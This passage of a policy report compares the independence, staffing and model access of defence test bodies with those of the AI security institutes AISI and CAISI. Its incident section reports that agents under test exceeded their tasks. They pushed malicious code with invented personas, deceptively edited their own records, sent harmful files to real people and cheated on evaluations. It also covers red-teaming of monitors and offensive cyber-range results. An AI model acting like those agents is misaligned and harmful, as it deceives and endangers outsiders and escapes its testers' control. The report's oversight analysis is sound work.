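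Ramo-Wooldridge's position was enough to cause trouble, even without proof that it had given dishonest advice. A company that fears its adviser will hold information back, and an adviser with less information gives worse advice. For the same reason, an AI developer would be sensible to refuse a tester whose parent company sold a competing model, however honest the testers were.

The Aerospace Corporation is now a federally funded research centre. Its own trustees choose its chief executive, so a general who dislikes its advice cannot simply replace the person in charge. But the military provides most of its income, agrees its work plan and controls the release of much of what it finds. An engineer there can tell a programme's managers that a rocket is not ready to launch, but if the managers disagree, the corporation has no separate duty to tell Congress.

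### Two disputed weapons and the Pentagon test office

The American armed services' own testers work for the same generals and admirals who want the weapons. By the early 1980s, a group in Congress believed that bad test results were being toned down as they were reported up the chain of command. In September 1983, against the Pentagon's wishes, Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose staff form the Pentagon test office. An operational test puts a weapon in the hands of ordinary troops under conditions close to combat. The services still run most of these tests, but the test office approves the plans, observes the trials and writes its own assessment.

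The law, with its later amendments, covers most of the five powers. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent, and must tell both houses of Congress the reasons for removing a director. The director reports directly to the defence secretary, and no other official may review the report first. The services may not begin operational tests of a major weapon until the director has approved the test plan. They may not start full production until the director has told the secretary and Congress whether the tests were adequate and the weapon was effective. The secretary may add comments to the report Congress receives but has no right to rewrite it.

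The Pentagon left the post empty for about a year and a half, until John Krings, a former test pilot, took it in April 1985. One of his first cases was the Sergeant York, an Army anti-aircraft gun on an old tank chassis. The Army had chosen the gun in 1981, but its radar had trouble telling helicopters from the background. Both the gun and its tests were controversial. Critics pointed out that range staff had blown up some of the target drones by remote control, and the Army replied that the gun had already hit those drones.

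Krings's office concluded that the Sergeant York was better than the gun it would replace but broke down too often and did not protect friendly troops adequately. In August 1985 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, cancelled it after the government had spent about $1.8 billion. The office's direct line to the secretary evidently mattered, since the Army wanted to continue. Weinberger's willingness to listen also helped, because the law could ensure only that he received the assessment.

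The dispute over the Bradley, an armoured vehicle that carries infantry into battle, took place mostly outside the new office. James Burton, an Air Force colonel on the defence secretary's staff, wanted to fire Soviet-type anti-tank weapons at Bradleys carrying their normal fuel and ammunition, to see what would happen to the soldiers inside. The Army's ballistics laboratory preferred to start with components and computer models. This was reasonable, because anti-tank weapons were already known to penetrate a Bradley, and destroying complete vehicles is an expensive way to collect data. But Burton thought the Army was avoiding the result it feared. In his memoir, *The Pentagon Wars*, he accused it of arranging tests so that the vehicles would not burn, including by filling fuel tanks with water.

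Burton had none of the director's legal protection. His superiors tried to post him elsewhere, members of Congress intervened, and after a second attempt to move him he retired in 1986. The Army eventually tested fully loaded Bradleys. It then added armour and internal liners to catch flying fragments, and moved the ammunition within the vehicle. Congress made realistic live-fire tests compulsory for such vehicles before full production, and in the 1990s it gave the test office oversight of the tests.

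The power to choose an evaluator's tasks must therefore include the power to choose the test conditions. The Army allowed tests of the Bradley, but there was a dispute over what to put in the fuel tank. An AI developer could similarly welcome an evaluation but give the testers a version of the model with less computing power or fewer tools than the one it planned to sell.

### The cuts of May 2025

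In late May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the test office to shrink from 94 staff to 46, leaving thirty civilians, fifteen members of the armed forces and one senior executive. He also ended its contractor support and put a Navy testing official in temporary charge. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. He expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year.

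The complaint about duplication has some merit, since the services employ far more testers than the office ever did. But Congress had doubted those testers' independence. The evidence that the office delayed weapons was also weak. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, asked the services about the programmes the test office had overseen since 2010, and they reported significant disputes over testing in about one in ten.

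Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cuts reckless and warned that the remaining staff might be unable to oversee important programmes properly. The Pentagon's stated reason was efficiency. CNN reported another possible motive: some officials resented the office's recent decision to oversee the testing of Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield. The timing of the cuts alone does not disprove the Pentagon's explanation.

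Hegseth left the director's formal powers unchanged. The director still had to approve test plans and write reports, but with half the staff and without the outside analysts. The law requires "sufficient professional staff" but gives no number, so the secretary decides what is sufficient. By 2026 the visible effect was this loss of capacity. The effect on weapons will take longer to appear, because faults that the office had no time to look for will first show up in the field. A legislature that wants to protect an evaluator should therefore set a minimum budget or staff size in law, or at least require the minister to justify a cut before making it.

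### Porton Down and the Salisbury nerve agent

Dstl has no statute like the test office's, but it provides one of the clearest recent examples of a government scientist correcting a minister. On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Chemists at Porton Down, Dstl's site nearby, identified the poison as Novichok, a nerve agent the Soviet Union had developed. The government blamed Russia.

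Later that month a German broadcaster asked the foreign secretary, Boris Johnson, how Britain could be so sure the poison had come from Russia. Johnson replied that the people at Porton Down had been "absolutely categorical" and that he had asked one of them himself. The Foreign Office also tweeted that the laboratory's analysis had made clear that the agent was produced in Russia.

On 3 April Gary Aitkenhead, Dstl's chief executive, told Sky News that his scientists had identified a military-grade Novichok, which probably only a state could make, but had not identified its precise source. He said the government had reached its conclusion by combining the laboratory's findings with other sources, such as intelligence. The Foreign Office deleted its tweet. Russian officials exploited the discrepancy, an embarrassment that a more timid official might have avoided by keeping quiet, but Aitkenhead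 kept his job.

The ministry could have dismissed Aitkenhead, and it controlled nearly all of Dstl's money, but his circumstances made it easier to be candid. International inspectors were about to test samples themselves, so an exaggerated claim would probably not have lasted. He did not dispute that Russia was responsible. He corrected a minister's account of what the laboratory had found, which is less dangerous than contradicting the policy based on it. His case is good evidence of a professional custom at Dstl, but such a custom protects an evaluator only while ministers respect it.

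AI evaluators should expect others to misuse their authority in the same way. AISI does not declare systems safe, but a minister or a company can easily say that a model has "been through AISI" and let the audience assume it passed. AISI's head needs to be able to correct that impression publicly the same day.

### CAISSI and the White House

The American institute has had trouble keeping a head. In April 2026 the administration appointed Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, and he was gone in less than a week. The Washington Post's sources said officials had pushed him out because of his work at Anthropic, at a time when the administration was fighting the company (summarized in Ukrainian by Сизов, 2026, *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*). His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months,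 and nobody gave a reason (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The director of NIST, Arvind Raman, then became acting head on top of his existing job (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

Recusal would address the fair concern about a recent Anthropic employee making decisions about Anthropic's models. AISI's chair dealt with a similar problem by selling his shares. If the Post's sources were right, the administration was treating past work for a company it disliked as disqualifying, which gives every later director a reason to consider which findings will please the administration.

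The centre's reporting line has moved too. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that three senior CAISSI officials would transfer to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leadership needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI.

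In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. Critics told the AP that politics might influence decisions on subjects as serious as bioweapons, and that someone might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had urged policymakers to give the centre more support.

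The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about CAISSI. It said that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and asked his council of science advisers for a report on the risks, and that he would ensure America continued to lead in the technology. It did not say who would see the centre's findings first, or whether anyone outside the centre could change them.

Both accounts rely partly on unnamed officials, but they agree that control was moving towards the White House. The informal reporting line is also a problem because Congress would not know whom to summon if a report disappeared. The acting head and the White House could each say that the other made the decision. This matters in practice because the centre stopped publishing its evaluations in June.

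A government can also weaken an evaluator without interfering with its tests, by leaving it out of major decisions. Сизов noted that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export-control order to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, and that Lutnick lifted the restriction once he was satisfied with the company's safety plans. CAISI, as it was then called, did not play a central part. It was also not among the federal bodies named in July in Gold Eagle, a new White House programme for coordinating the repair of software flaws.

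The campaign group ControlAI wants Congress to give the American institute permanent legal authority and make it a regulator outside the Commerce Department. A statute would at least stop a commerce secretary from abolishing the institute. Leaving the department would help less, because the pressure reported in October and November came from the White House, which has authority over every department. The test office's rules are a better model for protecting against that pressure, because they require that a dismissal be explained to Congress and give the office a right to report to Congress.

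### AISI inside the British government

AISI is a directorate, a part of a government department with no legal identity of its own. No Act of Parliament created it, so ministers can rename, redirect or close it without new legislation. They changed its name and remit in February 2025. When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, he broke up AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Under the changes set out in *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026), the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the central department that supports the prime minister.

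The break-up surprised many people. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) described technology policy as scattered across government and experts as divided about the result. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported that the new administration faced an urgent question in the Lords about its funding and strategy for AI and science. The move had an advantage for AISI because it brought the institute closer to the prime minister, who can overrule all other ministers.

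It did not separate testing from promotion, because the Cabinet Office also took over AI strategy and the job of spreading AI through the public sector. A new AI Taskforce beside the prime minister is also supposed to find opportunities for growth from AI. The department that employs the testers will therefore be a large user of the models they test. This is closer to the defence arrangement than before, because a ministry that depends on a product has a reason to want the truth about it. But the department also has deadlines and savings targets, and the people in charge of meeting them would not welcome a report that a popular model leaks data.

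Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026, when she stepped back for personal reasons. She is now AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce. Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credited her with building the institute's research and supporting the government's work on economic growth, and the AI minister thanked her for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas meant to attract data centres. It was surely useful for the prime minister to have an adviser with first-hand understanding of the test results. But it also meant that the person advising on whether to worry about a model had helped to run the tests and had growth policies to defend.

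AISI's access to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, produced results in November. On the 29th, its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, told him in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that capabilities might outrun the ability to control them, though they were highly uncertain about this. The next day, according to a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he read from the letter to a committee of senior MPs and promised to publish it that afternoon. He then proposed four principles, including that independent experts should check how developers manage risks.

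Few government laboratories get a warning to the head of government and into the newspapers within two days. But Burnham chose to release the letter, which supported his plan to put AI safety at the top of Britain's agenda for its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. A harder case would be if the directors wrote to warn him that the model his own civil servants were about to adopt was dangerous. They would have no right to publish that letter themselves.

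Ministers also speak for AISI in Parliament. In September Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, reported the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) included AISI among the organisations whose AI agents had recently taken serious actions that their operators did not intend. The government deserves credit for disclosing an embarrassing incident at its own evaluator, but Parliament heard about it from a minister who could have chosen to withhold it.

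MPs have been more worried about AISI's lack of power over companies than about its dependence on ministers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praised the institute's expertise but listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of a legal right to examine models and the lack of any power to stop one. The committee noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

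*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a test of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Overseers must be able to observe what someone does, make them justify it before a competent body, and impose consequences if the justification is poor. AISI falls short on all three, most obviously the last. Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration as strong for medical devices, because it can order recalls and withdraw a product's authorisation. The rating is one analyst's judgement, but few would dispute the contrast with AISI.

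The most effective pressure on AISI in 2026 came from a foreign government. In September the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Politico reported the request, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) recounts it. AISI regained access after 17 days. By October, developers could again share models with AISI without damaging their relations with the US government, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The White House did this without holding any of the five powers over AISI. Norway, or any other country without a leading AI company of its own, would be just as exposed to such pressure.

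### Would a law protect AISI?

The UK government committed to putting AISI on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. By December 2026 no such law existed, and the government sounded less keen on AI legislation in general. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reported the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, as saying that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models.

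Supporters of a statute disagree about what it should do. ControlAI proposes making AISI a regulator that can enforce safety standards on developers, though it would still sit under a government department. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues for an independent body at arm's length from ministers, which would improve the science of testing and support outside assessments. It argues against giving AISI regulatory powers.

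Reynolds's objection is serious against ControlAI's version. A developer facing compulsory tests or fines might release its model in Britain late or not at all, and the White House's request in September showed that the US government may have views too. The objection has hardly any force against a law that dealt only with AISI's relations with ministers, since no company would leave Britain over Parliament's say in dismissing AISI's director.

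Britain already has a model for such a law. The Office for Budget Responsibility forecasts the public finances and often tells chancellors that their plans do not add up. The Treasury funds it, but under a 2011 Act the chancellor needs the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss its chair. The Act also gives the office discretion over how it does its work and requires it to publish its forecasts. A similar law for AISI could give a Commons committee the same veto and let the directors report to Parliament and put findings that would help an attacker in a secret annex.

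One drawback is that Parliament would have to define the institute's tasks, and a definition written in 2023 would have included bias but might have missed AI agents that escape from test environments. Parliament could avoid most of this problem by setting the rules on appointments, funding and reporting while leaving the list of risks to the institute. The funding rules need the most care, given what happened to the Pentagon test office. A budget fixed for several years, with a duty to explain any cut to Parliament in advance, would be harder to halve in a week.

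Such a law would make AISI better protected than Dstl, which slightly weakens the case for the defence laboratory as a model of independence. Ministers created Dstl, as they did AISI, and sold most of its predecessor to form the company QinetiQ. Dstl has a longer history and a stronger scientific culture than AISI, but its constitutional position is nearly as weak.

### Five bodies and the five powers

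The table rates how well law, contract or an outside body limits the government's use of each power. "Strong" means the government cannot use the power alone, "partial" means it faces some real obstacle, and "weak" means it can use the power largely as it chooses. The ratings are judgements about formal protection, so a body with good customs can behave better than you would expect from its row.

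| Body | Appoint and dismiss the head | Set the budget | Choose the tasks | Block publication | Decide who receives reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dstl | Weak: the ministry decides | Weak: 93% of income comes from the ministry | Weak: ministry and other customers | Weak: the ministry controls release | Weak: reports go to the customer |
| Federally funded centre, such as the Aerospace Corporation | Strong: its trustees or parent body choose | Partial: agreements last up to five years, but the sponsor sets the funding | Weak: the sponsor agrees the work | Weak: the sponsor controls release of much of it | Weak: mainly the sponsor |
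| Pentagon test office | Partial: Senate consent to appoint; reasons to Congress for removal | Weak: the secretary halved its staff in 2025 | Strong: the law requires its assessment of major weapons | Partial: Congress must receive reports, but officials can classify material | Strong: the secretary and Congress, by law |
| AISI | Weak: no statutory protection | Weak: ministers decide | Weak: ministers narrowed its remit in 2025 | Weak: it publishes by custom | Weak: direct access to the prime minister, but no right to report to Parliament |
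| CAISSI | Weak: one director lasted less than a week | Weak: $10 million a year, with no guaranteed minimum | Weak: the administration sets them | Weak: public reports stopped in June 2026 | Weak: informal reporting to the White House |

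## How does a public laboratory get and keep people who can judge the technology?

In the early 1960s private contractors did most of the American government's research and development, and President Kennedy asked David Bell, director of the Bureau of the Budget, to report on whether officials could still supervise them. Bell prepared the report with the defence secretary, the president's science adviser and the heads of the agencies for space, atomic energy, science funding and the civil service (Kennedy, 1962, *Letter to the President of the Senate*).

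According to Acquisition Talk's *Government in-house talent and the Bell Report of 1962* (2021), Bell wanted the government to keep relying heavily on contractors, but to have enough competence of its own that their technical advice would not become the decision. An official who cannot judge a contractor's advice has to accept it, so in practice the contractor decides. Bell found "a serious trend toward eroding the competence" of the government's own laboratories, partly because contractors were competing with them for scarce scientists. The government was funding this competition, since its contracts paid the contractors' salaries.

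Bell proposed that the government give its laboratories significant and challenging work, give their directors more authority, loosen the civil service's rules on jobs, and raise salaries. He seems right to have looked beyond pay, because a good engineer who spends all day reading other people's reports will probably leave even if the pay is decent. A subcommittee of the Defense Science Board (1962), which advises the Pentagon, agreed with most of Bell's findings, and the full board unanimously approved the subcommittee's report that September.

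In October 1962, Congress accepted that federal pay should be comparable with private pay for similar work. The rules on jobs changed more slowly. In 1980, two Navy laboratories in California began a trial that replaced narrow grades with broad pay bands and linked raises to performance.

Bell's warning also applies to AI, but his remedies are harder to use there. Kennedy's government could restrain its contractors' salaries by changing the contracts. Private investors fund most of the salaries at AI companies, so a government can do little except offer people something other than high pay.

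### Careers, clearances and pay

Dstl and FFI mostly offer long careers. A graduate can join Dstl, work on explosives for twenty years and rise as a specialist. Dstl appoints its leading experts as Fellows. FFI also promotes researchers on their scientific record, so they do not have to become managers to advance. Long careers suit subjects that take a decade to learn and that few people outside government study.

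Security clearance limits whom Dstl and FFI can hire. Dstl generally accepts only British citizens who can get a high level of clearance, and FFI normally asks for Norwegian citizenship and clearance. The checks can take months. But clearance probably helps both laboratories keep people, because few other employers can use a scientist's secret knowledge of weapons such as torpedoes. Pay is modest by the standards of technology companies. Dstl has recently started graduates on around £30,000.

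The American contract laboratories have more freedom over pay. Staff at Lincoln Laboratory work for MIT, and staff at the Aerospace Corporation work for a non-profit company, so they are not on the ordinary federal pay scale, which stops just below $200,000. The government limits how much of one contractor employee's pay it will reimburse, but in 2024 that limit was about $650,000. This is enough to compete with most arms makers, though not with the leading AI companies for their best researchers.

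AISI has raised pay without leaving the civil service by adding a "technical talent allowance" to the normal salary. In its 2025 job advertisements, the allowance raised pay for the most senior technical posts from about £69,000 to £145,000. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the same ceiling applied to everyone below the senior leaders, and that many staff had given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Since £145,000 is about $195,000, those staff must have taken pay cuts of roughly 90% or more.

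Special hiring rules also help. British departments must normally fill civil-service jobs through open competition, but they can make temporary appointments without a competition, usually for up to two years. AISI has also recruited foreigners and let many people start after basic checks, with higher clearance required for particular work. The head of its red team, which attacks models' safeguards, is a 25-year-old American whom Dstl's nationality rule would have excluded. He chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco.

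AISI has recruited well. It reported in February 2024 that 23 researchers had started since October, and by May it had more than 30. By mid-2026 it had over 100 technical staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credited it with bringing top technical talent into government despite the lower salaries.

The main attraction of AISI is the work, as Bell would have recognised. Its researchers can examine models months before most outsiders, and their findings sometimes reach the prime minister within days. Recruitment therefore depends on this access. When the White House asked American companies to withhold new models in September 2026, it also threatened one of the best reasons to work at AISI.

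Some AISI staff see their time there as temporary, describing it as a "tour of duty". Between May and December 2026, AISI replaced its interim director with a chief executive, and its chief technology officer stepped back. The Applied Physics Laboratory, by contrast, has evaluated the US Navy's submarine-launched missiles since the late 1950s. Knowledge of a particular AI model goes out of date much faster than knowledge of missiles, so some turnover is healthy. But the ability to design a fair test and notice when it has gone wrong stays useful for longer. AISI would be wise to keep a permanent core of test designers, engineers and security staff, and to fill more of its research posts with people on short terms.

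Higher pay at AISI could also harm Dstl by drawing away its machine-learning specialists. AISI's junior technical posts started at about £65,000 in 2025, roughly twice what Dstl paid a new graduate. Losing specialists this way would repeat Bell's problem, except that both employers would be publicly funded.

### Radars, computing power and Inspect

Good people also need test equipment and facilities. FFI has a research ship for work on sonar and other underwater sensors, and Dstl has laboratories at Porton Down where chemists can handle nerve agents. Lincoln Laboratory is scientific adviser to the American missile range on Kwajalein, a Pacific atoll with several large radars. One of them, ALTAIR, has been in use since about 1970, with many upgrades. Because the physics of missile flight has not changed, engineers can compare measurements from different decades. New staff can also learn from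 colleagues who have used the same radar for years.

AI test equipment loses its value sooner. A set of questions becomes useless for testing a model if the answers get into its training data. A simulated computer network, known as a cyber range, is little help in comparing models once every new model can break into it.

The software that runs the tests lasts longer. In April 2024 AISI released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use and modify. A test in Inspect has three main parts. A dataset contains the tasks and, where possible, the correct answers. A solver sets out how the model will work on the tasks, including its prompts and tools. A scorer marks the result using a fixed rule or a second model. Inspect also records each step, so a researcher can check whether a model solved a task as intended or found a loophole.

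AISI has since added dozens of ready-made tests, a toolkit for confining AI agents while they work, and an engineering playbook that opened up more of its research software in June 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect. A new institute can therefore begin testing without first hiring a team to write these tools. If Inspect contains a mistake, many evaluators may share it, but outsiders can read the code and might find it, as they found the faults in Lincoln's intrusion data.

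AISI found in 2026 that raising the usual limits on how much computing power an agent could use changed its measured ability, and even how fast the best models appeared to be improving. An institute with too little computing power could therefore underestimate a model without noticing. This is especially concerning for the American institute, which has a much smaller budget.

### When agents under test acted against real people

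AISI made a serious safety mistake in July 2026 despite its skill at testing dangerous abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise that compared an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. The institute had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents open internet access because a human attacker would have it. Both choices were common practice in the field.

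On 28 July AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then discovered that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agent had invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the change. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent harmful files to real people, and one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

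AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most runs went as intended, as AISI pointed out, but Mythos 5 took part in only 43 and exceeded its task in about a fifth of them. A maintainer refused the malicious code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. It also admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse result.

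In some runs, an error in AISI's instructions made the task appear impossible without going beyond its intended scope. The error does not fully explain what happened, because agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI also had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it assumed that models with alignment training would not need that instruction.

AISI wrote that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It had some warning. In April it had reported that an agent confined on its research platform worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator. A week before the discovery, it reported that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. With that evidence, AISI should have had someone watching the agents as they worked.

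Weapons ranges have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. Their safety staff assume that a missile may go wrong, so they calculate how far it or its fragments could travel and keep people, ships and aircraft out of that area. Long-range missiles on test often carry a system that can end the flight, and a safety officer who does not work for the missile's project can order its use. American national ranges also limit the risk to the public, typically to one expected casualty in 10,000 launches.

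By these standards, AISI started its test without first making sure that the agent could not harm outsiders. Its staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The numerical limit would be difficult to copy, because nobody can yet calculate the chance that an agent will deceive a stranger. The other rules are easier to adapt. A tester can block the agent's route to outsiders, monitor the agent during the run, and give somebody outside the project the authority to stop the run.

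AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most evaluation work around the beginning of October. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute introduced tighter controls on internet access and monitoring during each run, and reassessed how it designed its tests. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped. AISI also planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

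The pause of about two months was a serious loss when AI was moving so fast, but carrying on would have been reckless. A missile that left the range in a fifth of its flights would be grounded until someone had dealt with the cause. The accident also prompted research by AISI, which in September tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulations and found that the model attempted unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than OpenAI's previous models.

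### The hardest simulated network

AISI's next major cyber range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security firm, and the NCSC reviewed its security design. In AISI's earlier ranges, testers planted a weakness for models to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network with no planted route, so the testers did not know in advance that there was a way in, and the models had no information that there was one.

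The models had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. They were given only that goal and had no human help. OpenAI's filters against hacking were off and the models had no internet access, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days, ending on 13 November, before the model's release. OpenAI published its own safety findings on 17 November.

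GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and a fault in the test infrastructure ended a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports median times and costs per run of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI saw the models form hypotheses, test them and build their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges.

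AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents the results as evidence of rapid progress since April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier range called The Last Ones. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports a newer Mythos Preview version's results on that range and on Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system.

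| Simulated network | Design | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small and weakly defended, with a planted route; 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts; newer version: 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Newer version of Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10; no earlier model had finished it |
| Zero Energy | Hardened company network, with no planted route | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

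AISI disclosed that a mistake in the test network's configuration had let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, without first breaking into the company's outer machines. The models still had no passwords, but their position was close to that of an intruder who is already inside. The result therefore shows a lot about what the models can do within a network but rather little about whether they could get in from outside. AISI will test the two separately in the next version.

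Other features made the range easier to attack than a well-defended company's network. It had automatic protection but no security team watching for intruders, and AISI had turned off one Windows protection that did not work properly in the simulation. On the other hand, the network was small and had no real users, who are often the easiest way in. AISI did not claim that the models could do the same to a live company without anyone noticing.

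The main finding holds despite these limits. Under identical conditions, a model from July always failed and two later models always succeeded. AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's rating of the newer models' cyber abilities as "Critical", the highest level on the company's scale. This gave the government independent evidence, where before it had relied on OpenAI's word.

### Can a public body keep up?

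AISI took five months to design, build and secure its Zero Energy cyber range, and OpenAI's models beat it the first time the institute used it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours. Comparing that with the five months is a little unfair, since a secure system takes longer to build than to break into, and how long a test stays difficult matters more.

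AISI needs five months to build one cyber range. The length of cyber tasks that models can reliably complete doubles in the same time, at the rate the AI minister gave Parliament in September. For a new range to stay difficult for a year after it opens, AISI has to design it for models 17 months ahead, which would handle tasks about ten times as long as today's (2 to the power of 17/5 is 10.6). Even this could be too little, because AISI has found that the doubling is getting faster.

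Hiring cannot match that rate. AISI's technical staff grew a little more than threefold in the two years to mid-2026, while two years of doubling every five months would multiply task length by almost 28. But the number of testers does not have to grow in proportion to task length, because tests are cheap to run and AISI can run many at once. Going by the median costs, all 23 successful runs on Zero Energy together cost roughly $7,000, far less than a single anti-ship missile. The shortage is of people who can design a hard test and set it up correctly.

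AISI can get more done with the same people by adding defenders to an existing range or starting the attacker further out, which should take less time than building a new range. It can also bring in outside firms, as it did with SpecterOps, and use AI models to check its work. In July its engineers used models to search the institute's research platform for configuration errors, and a similar search might have caught the mistake in Zero Energy. It would be sensible to use one company's model to check a test of another's, so that no model is used to check its own test.

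A test that a model passes cannot show the limit of its abilities. AISI called the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling". In November 2024 it had published a template for part of a safety case, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The template covered the argument that a model is safe because it cannot carry out cyber-attacks, which OpenAI could not honestly make for GPT-6.2 Astra.

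The case for releasing such a model has to rest on its safeguards and on the company's ability to notice misuse, so AISI will need more people who can test those. It already has some on its Control Red Team, which in July described its attempts to defeat the systems that AI companies use to monitor their models. The companies want people with the same skills and can pay them much more than £145,000.

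## How does the state get access to systems that companies own?

A defence ministry normally writes its access to a weapon into the development contract, before the weapon exists. An AI institute has to ask for access to a model that a company has already paid to develop and plans to sell around the world. The company can refuse, and a foreign government can also obstruct access, as AISI found in September 2026.

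### What a single buyer can demand

Few companies would develop a guided missile in the hope of finding customers later, because only governments may lawfully buy one, and usually only the company's own government will pay for the years of development. A sole buyer, or monopsonist, can insist on conditions that suppliers would ordinarily reject. A ministry typically orders extra missiles to fire in trials and requires the manufacturer to hand over test results, drawings and maintenance manuals. It may also put its own inspectors in the factory.

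American law gives the testers some of this power directly. For a major weapon, the director of the Pentagon test office decides how many examples the services must buy for operational testing, so a programme manager cannot save money by supplying too few. During those tests, the manufacturer's employees may do only the jobs that the services plan to give them in combat.

The federally funded research centres also have access that Section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation describes as "beyond that which is common to the normal contractual relationship". It covers suppliers' data, including proprietary data, as well as employees and facilities. The rule also bars the centres from competing with suppliers, who would otherwise be unlikely to accept such access, as the aircraft companies' complaints about Ramo-Wooldridge showed. The rule does not by itself force a manufacturer to open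 its files, so the Pentagon still has to obtain that right in its contract with the manufacturer.

The British government began to demand open accounts from defence suppliers after it overpaid one of them. In 1964 government auditors found that Ferranti had made far more profit on the Bloodhound anti-aircraft missile than officials had intended, and the company repaid £4.25 million. In 1968 government and industry agreed that officials setting a price without competition should have the same cost information as the supplier. That agreement lasted, with changes, until Parliament replaced it with the Defence Reform Act 2014.

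The Act and its regulations apply to most contracts worth £5 million or more that the ministry awards without competition, such as those for nuclear submarines, which only one British shipyard builds. The supplier must show that its costs are appropriate, attributable to the contract and reasonable. It must also keep records, let the ministry examine them, and report its costs in a standard form. The ministry can fine a supplier that fails to report. An independent body, the Single Source Regulations Office, recommends the profit rate and settles disputes. These rules cover only pricing, so the ministry's access to technical data still depends on the terms of each contract.

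### The missing data for the F-35

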